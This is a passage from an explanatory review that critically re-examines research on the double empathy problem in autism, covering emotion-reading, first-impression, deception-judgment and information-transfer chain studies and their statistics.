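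A more basic problem is that each group had only two narrators. The statistics suggest that other readers would probably also find the same two autistic narrators harder to follow, but they provide very little evidence about whether other autistic people would be harder to follow too.

*Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People* (Rum, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) used the full four-way design, with 141 autistic and 94 non-autistic readers from the Cambridge Autism Research Database. Five autistic and five non-autistic adults told stories from their lives. Each reader watched one storyteller from each group, without knowing who was autistic, and rated each storyteller's feelings continuously and on the 12 emotions.

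The table shows average correlations for the continuous ratings, calculated from the scores for each storyteller in the supplement to *Nuances of Double Empathy*.

| | Autistic storytellers | Non-autistic storytellers |
|---|---|---|
| **Autistic readers** | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| **Non-autistic readers** | 0.15 | 0.42 |

Neither group was reliably more accurate overall as readers or reliably easier to read as storytellers. The match effect is (0.229 + 0.422 − 0.415 − 0.150) / 2 = 0.043, on a scale from −1 to 1. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059), and the paper reports an effect size of d = 0.13, about an eighth of a standard deviation. On the 12 emotions, the match effect was about 0.4 points out of 100, well within chance.

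*Autistic individuals might be somewhat better at reading emotions* (Hedrih, 2026) covers the published version of the study and emphasizes its finding that autistic readers track autistic people's feelings more accurately than non-autistic readers do. The average difference was 0.08. But autistic readers still read the non-autistic storytellers much better than the autistic ones, so the finding does not mean that autistic people find each other easy to read.

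Much of the advantage also comes from one of the five autistic storytellers, with whom autistic readers averaged 0.05 and non-autistic readers −0.22. Leaving that storyteller out halves the match effect, to about 0.02. Autistic readers' next largest lead was with a storyteller both groups misread, where they averaged −0.43 and non-autistic readers −0.55. In both cases, autistic readers did better mainly by being less wrong. The groups scored almost the same with the two autistic storytellers who were easy to follow.

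The differences between storytellers were much larger. Average accuracy ranged from −0.49 for the hardest storyteller to read to 0.78 for the easiest, a range about 30 times the match effect, and both of these storytellers were autistic. One of the non-autistic storytellers was also nearly unreadable, at 0.04. Knowing who was speaking would therefore tell you much more about how well a stranger could follow them than knowing their neurotype would.

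This variation also makes the p-value of 0.059 less convincing. The analysis allowed some storytellers to be easier to read than others, but it assumed that the gap between autistic and non-autistic readers was otherwise the same for every storyteller in a group, which it plainly wasn't. Treating each storyteller's gap as a single data point gives a p-value of about 0.2, so there is little reason to expect the same match effect with ten new storytellers.

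The study had only five storytellers in each group, which makes it even less informative about target effects. Autistic storytellers scored 0.23 lower in the statistical model, but the margin of error is about 0.6 either way, so autistic people in general could be much harder to read than non-autistic people, or no harder at all.

Non-autistic readers reported feeling more empathy for the storytellers than autistic readers did, by 0.67 standard deviations, but were no more accurate, so the readers' views of themselves were a poor guide to their accuracy. The title of Steigman's (2026) press release about the study, *When We Misread Autistic People*, suggests that misreading may come from a mismatch. The better-supported conclusion is that these autistic readers were not measurably less accurate than the non-autistic ones. The autistic readers were volunteers able to do a detailed online task,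 so they don't represent all autistic people.

### Working out what someone is thinking

How good or bad someone feels may be easier to follow than exactly what they are thinking. For *Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism*, De Laet, Nijhof and Wiersema (2026) secretly filmed five pairs of strangers in Belgium, each with one autistic and one non-autistic adult. The pairs first got to know each other and then worked out the rules of a game. Afterwards, each person watched the recording and wrote down what they had been thinking.

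The readers were 55 autistic and 51 non-autistic adults. The video stopped at 38 moments when someone had reported a thought. A red circle marked that person, and the reader wrote what the person might be thinking. Four raters, one of them autistic, compared each guess with the reported thought and scored it 0 for no overlap, 1 for partial overlap or 2 for a close match.

De Laet and colleagues published their prediction of a match effect in advance, but didn't find one. Non-autistic readers were more accurate whichever group the target belonged to (p = 0.002), which is the reader effect that the deficit account predicts. There was no clear target effect. Readers guessed thoughts more accurately during the game than during the free conversation, and the difference was larger for non-autistic targets, perhaps because autistic people's thoughts strayed more from the task.

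Both groups of readers rated autistic targets as harder to work out, by about 7.6 points on a 100-point scale, although their guesses about these targets were not reliably worse. Autistic readers who did not suspect that the videos included autistic people also rated the autistic targets as harder to work out than the non-autistic ones, which is the opposite of what autistic people say in surveys.

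The autistic targets were all talking to someone non-autistic, so they may have been masking. An autistic reader might have done better with a target who was relaxing among autistic friends. De Laet and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. We therefore don't know whether matching would help when the reader, the target and the target's conversation partner are all autistic. But if it were enough for reader and target to share a neurotype, matched readers should still have done better with these videos.

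The reader effect is harder to interpret, because the Cambridge readers showed none. This difference may partly reflect how readers answered. In Cambridge they moved sliders, while in Belgium they had to put another person's thought into words. The family study suggests this could matter. Its autistic participants predicted their relatives' ratings well, but about half of them explained none of their predictions, compared with a quarter of the relatives. Heasman and Gillespie distinguish taking a perspective from sharing it, and the Belgian task requires both. No one has tested this explanation, and the two samples differ in other ways. Trouble with wording would not explain the missing match effect, because it would show up as a reader effect.

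### Reader, target and match effects compared

| Study | Reader effect | Target effect | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheppard and colleagues, events | Not tested | Autistic targets harder for three of four events | Can't be separated from the target effect |
| Cheang and colleagues, intensity of feeling | Not tested | Autistic narrators harder for happiness and sadness | Can't be separated from the target effect |
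| Cambridge study, feelings over time | None clear | None clear, with a wide margin of error | 0.04, p = 0.059 |
| Cambridge study, 12 emotions | None clear | None clear | 0.4 points out of 100, p = 0.56 |
| De Laet and colleagues, thoughts | Autistic readers less accurate | None clear | None clear |

The studies that most strongly support the double empathy problem had only non-autistic people judging others. Their results fit Milton's claim that non-autistic people misread autistic people, which matters in itself, but they can't show that a mismatch between neurotypes is the cause. When researchers added autistic judges, the advantage of judging someone of the same neurotype was either undetectable or very small. The most favourable estimate is 0.04, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.09, and the original analysis probably made that interval too narrow. It therefore looks unlikely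 that people are much better at following a stranger's feelings on video when the stranger shares their neurotype.

Real resemblance might still help more than these figures suggest. In the Cambridge experiment, the easiest and hardest storytellers to read were both autistic, so two people with the same diagnosis may show their feelings very differently. None of these experiments measured how alike each reader and target were. They also all used strangers on a screen, who couldn't notice a puzzled look and explain themselves.

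### Does it help to know the diagnosis?

People in surveys know which group they are answering about, but the readers in these experiments did not. De Laet and colleagues tentatively suggest that this difference explains why autistic people report understanding each other better. Knowing that someone shares your diagnosis may create a sense of belonging that feels like understanding, or it may improve understanding by helping you guess the other person's perspective. Both effects were unlikely in their own study, because autistic and non-autistic readers were equally poor at telling which targets were autistic.

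Rum, Genzer and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person*, tested how non-autistic viewers respond when told that a speaker is autistic. A 35-year-old autistic man told a story lasting under two minutes about a relationship that had ended and his fear that he would never have another. He recorded two introductions, one saying only that the story was true and the other adding that he was autistic. Ninety-nine social science and humanities students each watched one version.

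Those who heard that he was autistic judged his 12 emotions 0.47 standard deviations more accurately, but their second-by-second tracking of his feelings did not reliably improve. They were also keener to hear another story from him (0.73) and to meet him (0.65). In two further samples, one of science and engineering students and one of adults outside university, people also tended to show more empathy when told he was autistic, although the science and engineering students were no keener to hear from him again or to meet him.

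A label can't make a student's mind more like the storyteller's, so any gain in accuracy must come from what the student expects or how they pay attention. That would be good news, since expectations are easier to change than neurotypes. But the students judged only one storyteller, who told a single sad story. If they assumed that an autistic man who had lost a relationship must be especially unhappy, and this man was, their scores would rise even if they read him no better. The same assumption would make them less accurate about an autistic man who had recovered from the loss.

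## First impressions and judgements of honesty

People form opinions of strangers within seconds, often before trying to work out what the stranger is thinking. *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism* (Sasson, Faso and colleagues, 2017) combined three studies of first impressions of autistic people. In the largest, 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ recorded a one-minute mock audition for a reality show. The researchers took ten seconds from near the start of each audition and made five versions: video with sound, silent video, sound alone, a still image, and a transcript of the words.

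The raters were 214 students, and nobody mentioned autism to them. Each judged all 40 people in only one version, answering ten questions about each person on a scale from 0 to 3. Six questions were about traits such as awkwardness, likeability and trustworthiness, and four were about what the student would be willing to do, such as start a conversation with the person or sit next to them.

The autistic people averaged 1.46 and the non-autistic people 1.76. This gap is about two standard deviations, because average ratings varied little from person to person within each group. The gap was largest for awkwardness, at nearly three standard deviations. The students also found the autistic people less likeable and were less willing to talk to them, sit next to them or spend free time with them. They rated the two groups about equally on intelligence and trustworthiness.

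When the students read only the transcripts, the gap shrank to 0.29 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sasson and colleagues conclude that style, not substance, causes the bad impressions. But with only 20 people in each group, a modest difference in how people respond to the words could have gone unnoticed, and ten seconds of an audition contain little substance to judge. A still image was enough to produce the gap, and adding voice and movement didn't widen it. So unusual movement, which Edey's team proposed as a source of misreading, can't be the whole reason for these impressions.

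The two smaller studies gave similar results. In one, an experimenter wearing camera glasses chatted with 12 autistic and 16 non-autistic adults, and 37 students rated still frames from the recordings. Their ratings of a person did not improve over ten different frames. In the other, 98 adults watched two- to four-second clips of boys aged about 12 and judged the autistic boys more awkward and less likely to have many friends.

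*First Impressions Towards Autistic People* (Wanigasekera, Maybery and colleagues, 2025) pooled 221 effects from 21 articles. Observers generally formed worse impressions of autistic people than of non-autistic people in every format except transcripts, and the differences were typically moderate to large. They were larger for social presentation and for how much observers wanted to get to know the person than for personality traits. Some evidence also indicated that observers' knowledge of autism and the quality of their contact with autistic people affected their impressions. Each article supplied about ten effects on average, many of them presumably ratings of the same people on different traits, so there are fewer than 221 independent results. Even so, observers' worse impressions of autistic people are one of the more dependable findings in the field.

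But this finding is about dislike, which is different from misreading someone. There is no correct answer to whether you would enjoy sitting next to a stranger. Even when viewers guess about facts, an unkind guess, such as that an autistic person has few friends, may be accurate. In the camera-glasses study, the autistic adults scored much higher than the non-autistic adults on a loneliness questionnaire (54.5 against 40.2). These ratings matter for autistic people's lives, but they can't show that non-autistic people fail to predict autistic minds.

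### Does misreading cause dislike?

The two could still be connected. Alkhaldi and colleagues tested this with the silent clips from Sheppard's experiment. Each person in the clips had a readability score, which was the percentage of Sheppard's viewers who had correctly guessed what that person was reacting to. Thirty-one new non-autistic viewers then rated each person from 1 to 6 on nine qualities, including likeability, trustworthiness and awkwardness.

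People who were easier to read tended to be rated more favourably, with a correlation of 0.58. The correlation was 0.63 among another 30 viewers, who knew what each person was reacting to. Controlling for diagnosis lowered the correlations to 0.45 and 0.52, so viewers also tended to prefer the more readable people within each group. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on the same 30 people being rated. A 95% interval for the first runs from about 0.28 to 0.78.

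A correlation like this can arise in several ways. Misreading someone may cause dislike, either because understanding people is rewarding in itself or because an unreadable person seems unpredictable and therefore untrustworthy. People may also make less effort to understand someone they already dislike. Or some people may behave unusually, which makes their reactions hard to interpret and also puts viewers off.

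The last explanation seems the most likely. The viewers who rated people didn't know what had happened to them, so they had little chance to notice that they were misreading anyone. Sasson's students disliked people after seeing only a still image, without trying to guess their thoughts. The reverse explanation, that viewers misread people because they dislike them, has a different problem. The viewers who guessed the events were not the ones who gave the ratings, so the raters' dislike can't have spoiled the guesses, although both groups may have disliked the same people.

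The correlations also leave out the ten people whom the researcher kept waiting. Alkhaldi and colleagues excluded them partly because viewers could identify the wait by elimination. Still, viewers recognised this situation most easily and rated these people least favourably, which shows that a readable reaction can make a bad impression. Viewers who didn't know about the wait rated autistic and non-autistic people equally badly. Those who did know rated the non-autistic people somewhat better than the autistic ones, perhaps because they excused irritation only when it took a familiar form.

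### Autistic raters and the effect of a diagnosis

Autistic raters shared the dislike of autistic people, which we would not expect if it came from a mismatch. In *Effect of Diagnostic Disclosure on First Impressions of Autistic Adults*, DeBrabander, Morrison and colleagues (2019) showed Sasson's ten-second videos to 32 autistic and 62 non-autistic adults. Both groups rated the autistic people as more awkward and less attractive, and were less interested in talking to them or spending time with them.

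*The influence of interpersonal synchrony and autism on impressions of dyadic interactions*, which summarises the work of DeBrabander's team, notes that a person's diagnosis made less difference to whether autistic raters wanted to spend time with them, which is some sign of a match effect. But most of the pattern is a target effect. Autistic people seem to have absorbed many of the same standards as non-autistic people for what looks awkward. Cai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Autistic adults form first impressions from voices in similar ways*, likewise found that autistic and non-autistic listeners rated the trustworthiness of recorded voices similarly and needed similar amounts of speech to form an opinion.

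Autistic people usually make a better first impression when raters know their diagnosis. In *First impressions of adults with autism improve with diagnostic disclosure* (Sasson and Morrison, 2017), 215 non-autistic observers judged 40 autistic and non-autistic people, who were presented with no label, a correct label or a false one. The observers rated autistic people more favourably when they were correctly labelled as autistic than when they had no label or were labelled as non-autistic or as having schizophrenia. Observers also rated non-autistic people more favourably when they were falsely labelled as autistic.

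A false diagnostic label can't help observers understand a person better, so at least some of the improvement in this experiment must come from observers judging more leniently. Observers who knew more about autism also gave autistic people better ratings, but those with more autistic traits did not. Knowing about autism therefore seems to have mattered more for liking autistic people than being similar to them.

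*Variability in first impressions of autistic adults made by neurotypical raters* reports that disclosing a diagnosis generally improved impressions among 505 non-autistic raters, but worsened them among those with strongly negative views of autism. Raters' willingness to interact depended more on the rater than on which of the 20 autistic adults they saw. Awkwardness was the only rating that depended more on the person being rated. Employers may be fairly receptive to disclosure, since *Disclosing an autism diagnosis improves ratings* found that it raised ratings of autistic job candidates on every measure. Adding information about autism did not raise them further.

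Among DeBrabander's autistic raters, however, a correct label did not improve ratings of autistic people and made them seem slightly more awkward. This counts against the idea that knowing you share a diagnosis with someone is enough to make you warm to them, at least when you have seen only ten seconds of video.

### Truthful people who seem deceptive

Honesty is a better test of misreading than likeability because an experimenter can know who is lying. In *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, Lim, Young and Brewer (2021) left 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults in a room with an envelope and told them it held $20. The researchers told them not to take the money and to answer every question about it truthfully. An interviewer then questioned them on camera, and all of them correctly said they hadn't taken it.

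Each of 1,410 online participants watched one interview. About half judged whether the person was truthful and whether they had taken the money, which gave a suspicion score from 2 to 12. The autistic people scored 0.86 points higher than the non-autistic people (95% interval 0.39 to 1.33). The other participants judged credibility and rated the autistic people lower on competence and character, but not clearly lower on how caring they seemed. The difference in suspicion is an error and not just an unfavourable opinion, because viewers were further from the truth about the autistic people on average. It doesn't mean that most viewers thought the autistic people were lying.

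Lim and colleagues expected behaviours that people associate with lying to explain the gap in suspicion between autistic and non-autistic people. They coded how much each person looked away, fidgeted, took figures of speech literally, failed to take turns in conversation or showed little emotion. Autistic people looked away 35% of the time and non-autistic people 29%, but the groups showed no statistically reliable difference in this or any other behaviour, and none of the behaviours explained the gap. Viewers often said they had relied on eye contact, but people who looked away more did not receive higher suspicion scores once the researchers accounted for the other behaviours.

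Six trainee psychologists who didn't know anyone's diagnosis rated the autistic people as more likely than the non-autistic people to have some mental health or developmental condition. That general impression helped explain the autistic people's lower ratings for competence and character, but it didn't clearly explain the suspicion towards them.

A later study, *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview* (Logos, Lim and colleagues, 2025), coded many more behaviours. In it, 43 autistic and 41 non-autistic adults answered questions in a police-style interview about an online chat on hacking. The autistic adults paused for longer before and during their answers (1.38 seconds on average against 1.20) and took more remarks literally. Their pitch also varied more, contrary to the flat voice that textbooks describe. These three differences were the clearest, but none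 remained significant after correction for the number of behaviours tested. Eye contact was similar, at 60% and 64% of the interview. No one has yet found a single behaviour that explains why autistic adults might look dishonest.

The setting may also matter. Sasson's students saw no difference in trustworthiness, and Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock jurors found autistic witnesses as credible as others. Those witnesses were describing an event and had no obvious reason to lie, whereas Lim's participants were suspected of theft. A viewer who is already looking for a lie may treat anything odd as evidence of one. But *The effect of autistic behaviors on evaluations of deception* found that people who showed behaviours common in autism seemed slightly more deceptive even in interviews about ordinary biographical facts.

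Lim's viewers then read that they should suppose the person was autistic, and rated the person again. The gap in suspicion fell from 0.86 to 0.20 points and was no longer reliable, but a gap in competence ratings remained. The drop in suspicion fits the findings of *As warm as competent, really?*, in which participants rated autistic people as a group at 2.8 for friendliness and 6.7 for morality. People apparently don't think of autistic people as dishonest, but they may suspect an individual whose autism they don't know about.

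Everyone in Lim's experiment was telling the truth, so viewers who became less suspicious of everybody after disclosure would have judged more accurately. Because the videos included no autistic liars, we can't tell whether disclosure helped viewers recognise honesty or only made them more trusting.

### Do autistic people deceive more?

The evidence doesn't suggest that autistic people lie more often than non-autistic people, so it doesn't justify extra suspicion of them. *Differences in naturalistic deception between autistic and neurotypical individuals* (Bharadwaj, Sweller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies with 430 autistic and 430 neurotypical participants, and pooled the results of ten. Autistic participants deceived less in hide-and-seek tasks, where misleading the other player is part of the game. The two groups didn't differ significantly in temptation tasks, where someone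 breaks a rule in private and can then lie about it.

The hide-and-seek result may reflect ability more than honesty, since planting a false belief requires a player to keep track of what the opponent knows. It also may not apply to adults, whom researchers have studied much less than children. *The Brunswik Lens Model* (Blackhurst, Warmelink and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies of adults. In a computer game with a prize, autistic adults chose to deceive as often as non-autistic adults, and in a questionnaire, the two groups were about equally inclined to lie in everyday situations. Neither study involved lying face to face. The results do not fit the stereotype that autistic people cannot lie, but none of them is a reason to trust autistic people less.

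### How a cue becomes misleading

Blackhurst and colleagues use a model that distinguishes a cue's validity, which is how strongly it is associated with lying, from its utilisation, which is how strongly it leads an observer to infer a lie. Observers can go wrong by relying on a cue that has no validity, or by applying a cue that is valid for the people they know to people for whom it isn't.

Here is an invented example in which half the people in each group are lying.

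| | Truth-tellers who look away | Liars who look away | Chance that someone who looks away is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 20% | 40% | 40 / (20 + 40) = 67% |
| **Group B** | 60% | 60% | 60 / (60 + 60) = 50% |

In group A, looking away is a useful clue to lying. An observer who grew up in that group might learn to treat everyone who looks away as a liar, and would be right about 60% of its members. In group B, the same rule does no better than chance, and the observer accuses 60% of honest people instead of 20%. Avoiding this requires knowing what is normal for group B, which someone who has mostly met people from group A won't know. This is the kind of failure of prediction Milton describes, but it comes from the observer's experience and doesn't require the observer's mind to work differently from theirs.

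Eye contact is a poor real-life example because looking away seems to be of little or no use as a sign of lying in anyone, though judging people by it will still harm whichever group looks away more. The amount of detail in a story may be a better example. In the interviews used as test material in *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies* (Dando, Buchanan and Maras, 2026), two truthful women gave 24 and 27 separate pieces of information, and two liars gave 12 and 11.

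An honest autistic person may fall short on this cue, but probably not by saying less overall. The autistic adults in Logos's interviews gave about as many details as the others (67 and 70). Logos and colleagues cite work by Bagnall's team in which autistic suspects in a mock investigation gave as many accurate details as non-autistic suspects, but more often left out details that could have shown their innocence. A detective who expects an innocent person to mention those facts could take their absence as a sign of guilt. But to work for one group and fail for the other, the cue would also have to separate liars from truth-tellers less well among autistic people, and Blackhurst and colleagues point out that researchers don't yet know which cues autistic adults give when they lie.

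Dando and colleagues tested how well autistic people judge honesty in others. Each of 201 autistic and 193 non-autistic adults watched one of the four interviews and decided whether the woman was telling the truth. The two groups believed the truthful women about equally often, 68% and 70% of the time. When the woman was lying, only 26% of autistic viewers judged correctly, compared with about 45% of non-autistic viewers.

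Autistic viewers believed liars slightly more often than honest people (74% against 68%), so they showed no sign of telling the two apart. They were not simply more trusting, because they believed honest people no more often than non-autistic viewers did. They were also more confident in their answers. This looks like the reader effect that the deficit account predicts, although the result depends on only two liars, whom other viewers might have found unusually easy or hard to catch. Neither Dando's experiment nor Lim's had autistic and non-autistic viewers judge speakers of both neurotypes, so it is still unknown whether autistic people are better at recognising each other's honesty.

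## Passing information from person to person

Most of the people judging others in the experiments so far could only watch them on a screen. In a diffusion chain, people talk in pairs, in the same room. One person hears a story and tells it to a second, who tells it to a third, and so on, as in the children's game of telephone. At each step, the experimenter counts how many of the original details remain. The method goes back to Frederic Bartlett's work on memory, published in 1932.

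Passing a story along a chain of people tests understanding less directly than asking someone to guess another person's thoughts, because it depends largely on memory. But the teller also has to judge what the listener has followed, and the listener has to understand how the teller puts things. If people do this better with someone who thinks like them, chains of people with the same neurotype should keep more of the story than mixed chains.

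### The bear story

Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020), in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, brought the method into autism research with 72 adults in Edinburgh. The participants were placed in nine chains of eight people. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between non-autistic and autistic people. The groups were similar in age, education and IQ, and everyone knew which kind of chain they were in.

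The story had 30 details and followed a bear on a surreal adventure, so nobody could fill the gaps by guessing what came next. A researcher read it to the first person and left the room. The second person came in, heard the story from the first, and told it to the third. Each person's score was the number of details they passed on.

On the deficit account, autistic people are worse at telling or listening, so the autistic chains should lose the most information and the mixed chains should fall in between. On the mismatch account, the mixed chains should lose the most, because every retelling crosses from one neurotype to the other.

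People in the mixed chains passed on the fewest details, 8.92 on average, against 12.40 in the non-autistic chains and 12.96 in the autistic ones. The autistic chains therefore showed no disadvantage. Since the retellings in a mixed chain run in both directions, its average can stand for both kinds of cross-neurotype understanding. The match effect is then (12.40 + 12.96) / 2 − 8.92, or about 3.8 details out of 30. These results fit the double empathy account much better than any from the triangle clips or the filmed stories.

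### Where the mixed chains fell behind

Crompton and colleagues' figures show a slower loss of detail in the mixed chains than in the non-autistic chains, although they describe the loss in the mixed chains as "significantly faster" and their abstract refers to a steeper decline. They fitted a straight line to the scores for each kind of chain. The line falls by 2.15 details with each person in the non-autistic chains, and by 1.58 in the mixed chains (−2.15 + 0.57 = −1.58, where 0.57 is the model's adjustment to the slope for mixed chains). The author manuscript and the published article contain the same figures and wording, so this isn't a printing error.

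The mixed chains were furthest behind at the start. According to the fitted lines, they trailed the non-autistic chains by about 5.5 details at the first person and 1.5 at the eighth. The first tellers' actual scores, which Crompton and colleagues list in a supplement, also show an early gap.

| Chains | Details passed on by the three first tellers | Average over all eight people | Fitted loss per person |
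|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-autistic** | 25, 20, 19 | 12.40 | 2.15 |
| **Autistic** | 24, 19, 18 | 12.96 | 2.06 |
| **Mixed** | 23, 15, 15 | 8.92 | 1.58 |

The first tellers in the mixed chains averaged 3.7 fewer details than those in the non-autistic chains. The average gap over the other seven positions was 3.5, so in number of details, the mixed chains were about as far behind after one person as later on.

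All three of these first tellers were non-autistic, because every mixed chain began with a non-autistic person. Like every other first teller, they had heard the story from the researcher, so no autistic person had yet passed it on. Crompton and colleagues suggest that these tellers may have felt anxious about talking to an autistic person, or may have simplified the story on purpose to help. Either would be a real problem for autistic listeners, who would get less information than other people do. But the cause would be knowing the listener's diagnosis, which could have this effect even if autistic and non-autistic minds worked in the same way.

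The early gap could also be chance. Two people who passed on 15 details each account for most of it, and a simple test of 25, 20 and 19 against 23, 15 and 15 gives a p-value of about 0.3. Because a poor start puts everyone later in the chain at a disadvantage, the researchers also expressed each score as a percentage of what the first person in that chain passed on. By this measure, the mixed chains averaged 52%, the non-autistic chains 59% and the autistic chains 64%, so the mixed chains lost a somewhat larger share after the first teller. The slopes did not differ reliably (p = 0.35), and since every chain starts at 100%, the extra loss must have happened early, perhaps at the first handover or two.

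Another problem is the small number of chains. People can pass on only what they have received, so if the first teller leaves out half the story, the next seven people all get low scores, however well they understand each other. The analysis treated the 72 scores as independent, but the experiment had only nine independent results, one for each chain, with three chains of each kind. Even if the kind of chain made no difference, all three mixed chains would do worse than all three non-autistic chains one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six are mixed.

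### Rapport and copying in the first chains

After the story, people rated how easy, enjoyable, successful, friendly and awkward they had found each of their two neighbours in the chain. Crompton and colleagues compared the ratings using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. If the factor for a difference between two groups is 10, the results are ten times as probable if there is a difference as if there is none. A factor near 1 hardly favours either hypothesis, and a factor below 1 favours no difference. The team decided in advance to require a factor of 6.

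When listeners rated the person who had told them the story, the factor for a difference between non-autistic and mixed chains was 62, with lower ratings in the mixed chains. The factor for a difference between autistic and mixed chains was 5.86, just short of the threshold. When tellers rated their listeners, the factors were 6.55 and 0.57 respectively. So the evidence that rapport was lower in mixed chains comes mostly from the comparison with non-autistic chains. The evidence that autistic people got on better in autistic chains than in mixed ones was moderate for listeners and absent for tellers.

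People in the same project also watched each other build towers from dried spaghetti and modelling clay. Axbey, Beckmann and colleagues (2023), in *Innovation through neurodiversity*, asked 351 raters to pair up photographs of the towers that looked most alike. The raters correctly paired neighbouring towers from non-autistic chains 58% of the time, from autistic chains 56% and from mixed chains 54%, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The builders had been trying to make their towers tall, and height did not differ reliably between the three types of chain.

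Axbey and colleagues interpret the lower similarity in mixed chains as a sign of innovation. In the story task, however, departing from the original counts as a failure, so mixed chains are judged badly in one task and well in the other for doing much the same thing. The differences are also tiny, and having hundreds of raters doesn't make up for having only nine chains of towers. People may copy someone of their own neurotype slightly more closely, but this experiment can't establish that.

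### The replication

The same group then ran a much larger study as a registered report, in which a journal reviews and accepts the plan before the researchers collect the data. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) tested 311 adults, 154 of them autistic, in 54 chains of up to six people across Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. While planning this study, the researchers had reanalysed the 2020 scores with the chain as the unit of analysis and found that the kind of chain accounted for 52% of the variation between chains. That is a very large effect, but with only nine chains, a standard analysis of variance gives it a p-value of about 0.11.

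The new study fixed several weaknesses of the first. Half of the mixed chains began with an autistic person. The statistical models gave each chain its own starting level and rate of loss, so one bad start was no longer counted as evidence six times. Each chain passed on two texts with 30 details each, a new surreal story and a factual passage about an obscure scientific subject. About a third of participants were not told which kind of chain they were in.

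Crompton and colleagues predicted that the mixed chains would keep fewer details and lose them faster. The first prediction was a fair test of the 2020 result. For the second, they again misread the slope, citing 0.57 as evidence of faster loss.

Neither prediction came true. The kind of chain made no significant difference to how many details people passed on from either text. For the surreal story, the scores were about eight times as probable under a model that ignores the kind of chain as under one in which autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains differ (a Bayes factor of 7.91). For the factual passage, they were 125 times as probable. Someone who began by thinking the two models equally likely should end up about 89% confident in the simpler one based on the story alone, or about 99% based on the factual passage alone.

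These factors compare "no difference" with the software's default range of plausible differences, so they don't rule out a very small effect. But the 2020 effect was large, and one that size should have been easy to see with six times as many chains.

In the surreal story, autistic chains did lose details faster than non-autistic ones (p = 0.042), a difference that nobody had predicted. In the model, the loss is proportional to the logarithm of a person's position in the chain, because most details disappear early. Between the first and the sixth person, a non-autistic chain loses 5.29 × ln 6, or about 9.5 details, and an autistic chain loses 7.02 × ln 6, or about 12.6. The difference of 3.1 details has a 95% interval from 0.2 to 6.0. This fits the deficit account, under which autistic chains should lose the most. The evidence is weak, because the result only just passed the usual threshold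 and was one of many that the team examined, but it is no weaker than some of the findings that researchers have cited for the other side.

The scoring also counts details that go missing but not new errors. If a blue windmill in the story becomes a blue castle, the listener has probably misheard or misunderstood something, whereas if the windmill disappears, someone may only have forgotten it. Crompton and colleagues tried to count such distortions but gave up because their coders agreed less than 60% of the time. So the chains may measure memory more than misunderstanding, and this applies to the 2020 result as well.

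### Rapport and disclosure in the replication

People again rated their neighbours on the five rapport questions, this time on a combined scale from 0 to 500. The table shows the estimated differences with their 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Ratings by the teller | Ratings by the listener |
|---|---|---|
| **Autistic chains, compared with non-autistic** | −33.3 (−53.7 to −12.9) | −20.8 (−42.0 to 0.4) |
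| **Mixed chains, compared with non-autistic** | −35.8 (−56.2 to −15.4) | −22.3 (−43.7 to −0.9) |
| **Not told the diagnoses, compared with told** | −17.8 (−35.4 to −0.2) | −19.8 (−38.2 to −1.4) |

Non-autistic chains had the highest rapport. Autistic chains scored 2.5 points higher than mixed chains for tellers and 1.5 points higher for listeners, which are tiny differences on a 500-point scale.

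There is still a hint of a positive match effect in these figures, although it is small and uncertain, and people in autistic chains rated their partners barely higher than people in mixed chains did. If each autistic person in a pair simply lowered the ratings by a fixed amount, ratings in mixed chains should fall halfway between those in the other two, at about −17 for tellers and −10 for listeners. They were 19 points lower than that for tellers and 12 points lower for listeners.

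Rapport was slightly higher when people knew the diagnoses, by about 4% of the scale. This fits the finding that people form better impressions of autistic people whose diagnosis they know. But the estimate is an average over all the chains, including those where people were told that everyone was non-autistic, so greater tolerance of autistic behaviour may not fully explain the difference. In the mixed chains, rapport did not rise when people met the same partner again for the second text, although the team had expected it to.

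The paper calls the effect of disclosure on the number of details "negligible". However, the Bayes factors in favour of leaving disclosure out of the model are 0.85 for the story and 0.41 for the factual passage, so the data slightly favour keeping it in, by 1.2 to 1 and 2.4 to 1 respectively. This evidence is too weak to show an effect or to dismiss one.

### Claims that go beyond the results

In their discussion, Crompton and colleagues write that autistic people particularly enjoyed talking to other autistic people, and that people preferred learning from someone of their own neurotype. The table doesn't support either statement for autistic people. Tellers in autistic chains gave clearly lower ratings than tellers in non-autistic chains, and almost the same ratings as tellers in mixed chains. In their results section, Crompton and colleagues call the difference between autistic and mixed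 chains negligible. Half of the people in a mixed chain are non-autistic, so its average doesn't show what the autistic members thought of their partners.

The University of Edinburgh's announcement, *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate*, said that autistic people preferred learning from other autistic people and that the 2025 findings confirm those of the smaller 2020 study. The new study confirms at most half of the earlier findings. Both studies found that autistic chains kept about as many details as non-autistic chains. But mixed chains did worse only in the 2020 study, and that result was why people cited it as evidence for the double empathy problem. The announcement mentions that all three kinds of group performed equally well in 2025, yet it also attributes autistic people's social difficulties to differences between autistic and non-autistic communication. The 2025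 experiment can't be evidence for that, because its mixed groups had no extra difficulty.

Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025) lists four findings, all about rapport, and omits the result on accuracy. The research team is much more candid on its own web page, the Salvesen Mindroom Research Centre's *Diversity in Social Intelligence Replication Project*, where it reports finding no difference in information transfer and acknowledges that this contrasts with the earlier study.

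### Why the two studies disagree

Crompton and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the second study's participants were more varied. They came from three sites and had a wide range of IQs, and 40 of the autistic participants had identified themselves as autistic without a clinical diagnosis. Differences in age, gender or ethnicity between neighbours in a chain might therefore have mattered more than differences in neurotype.

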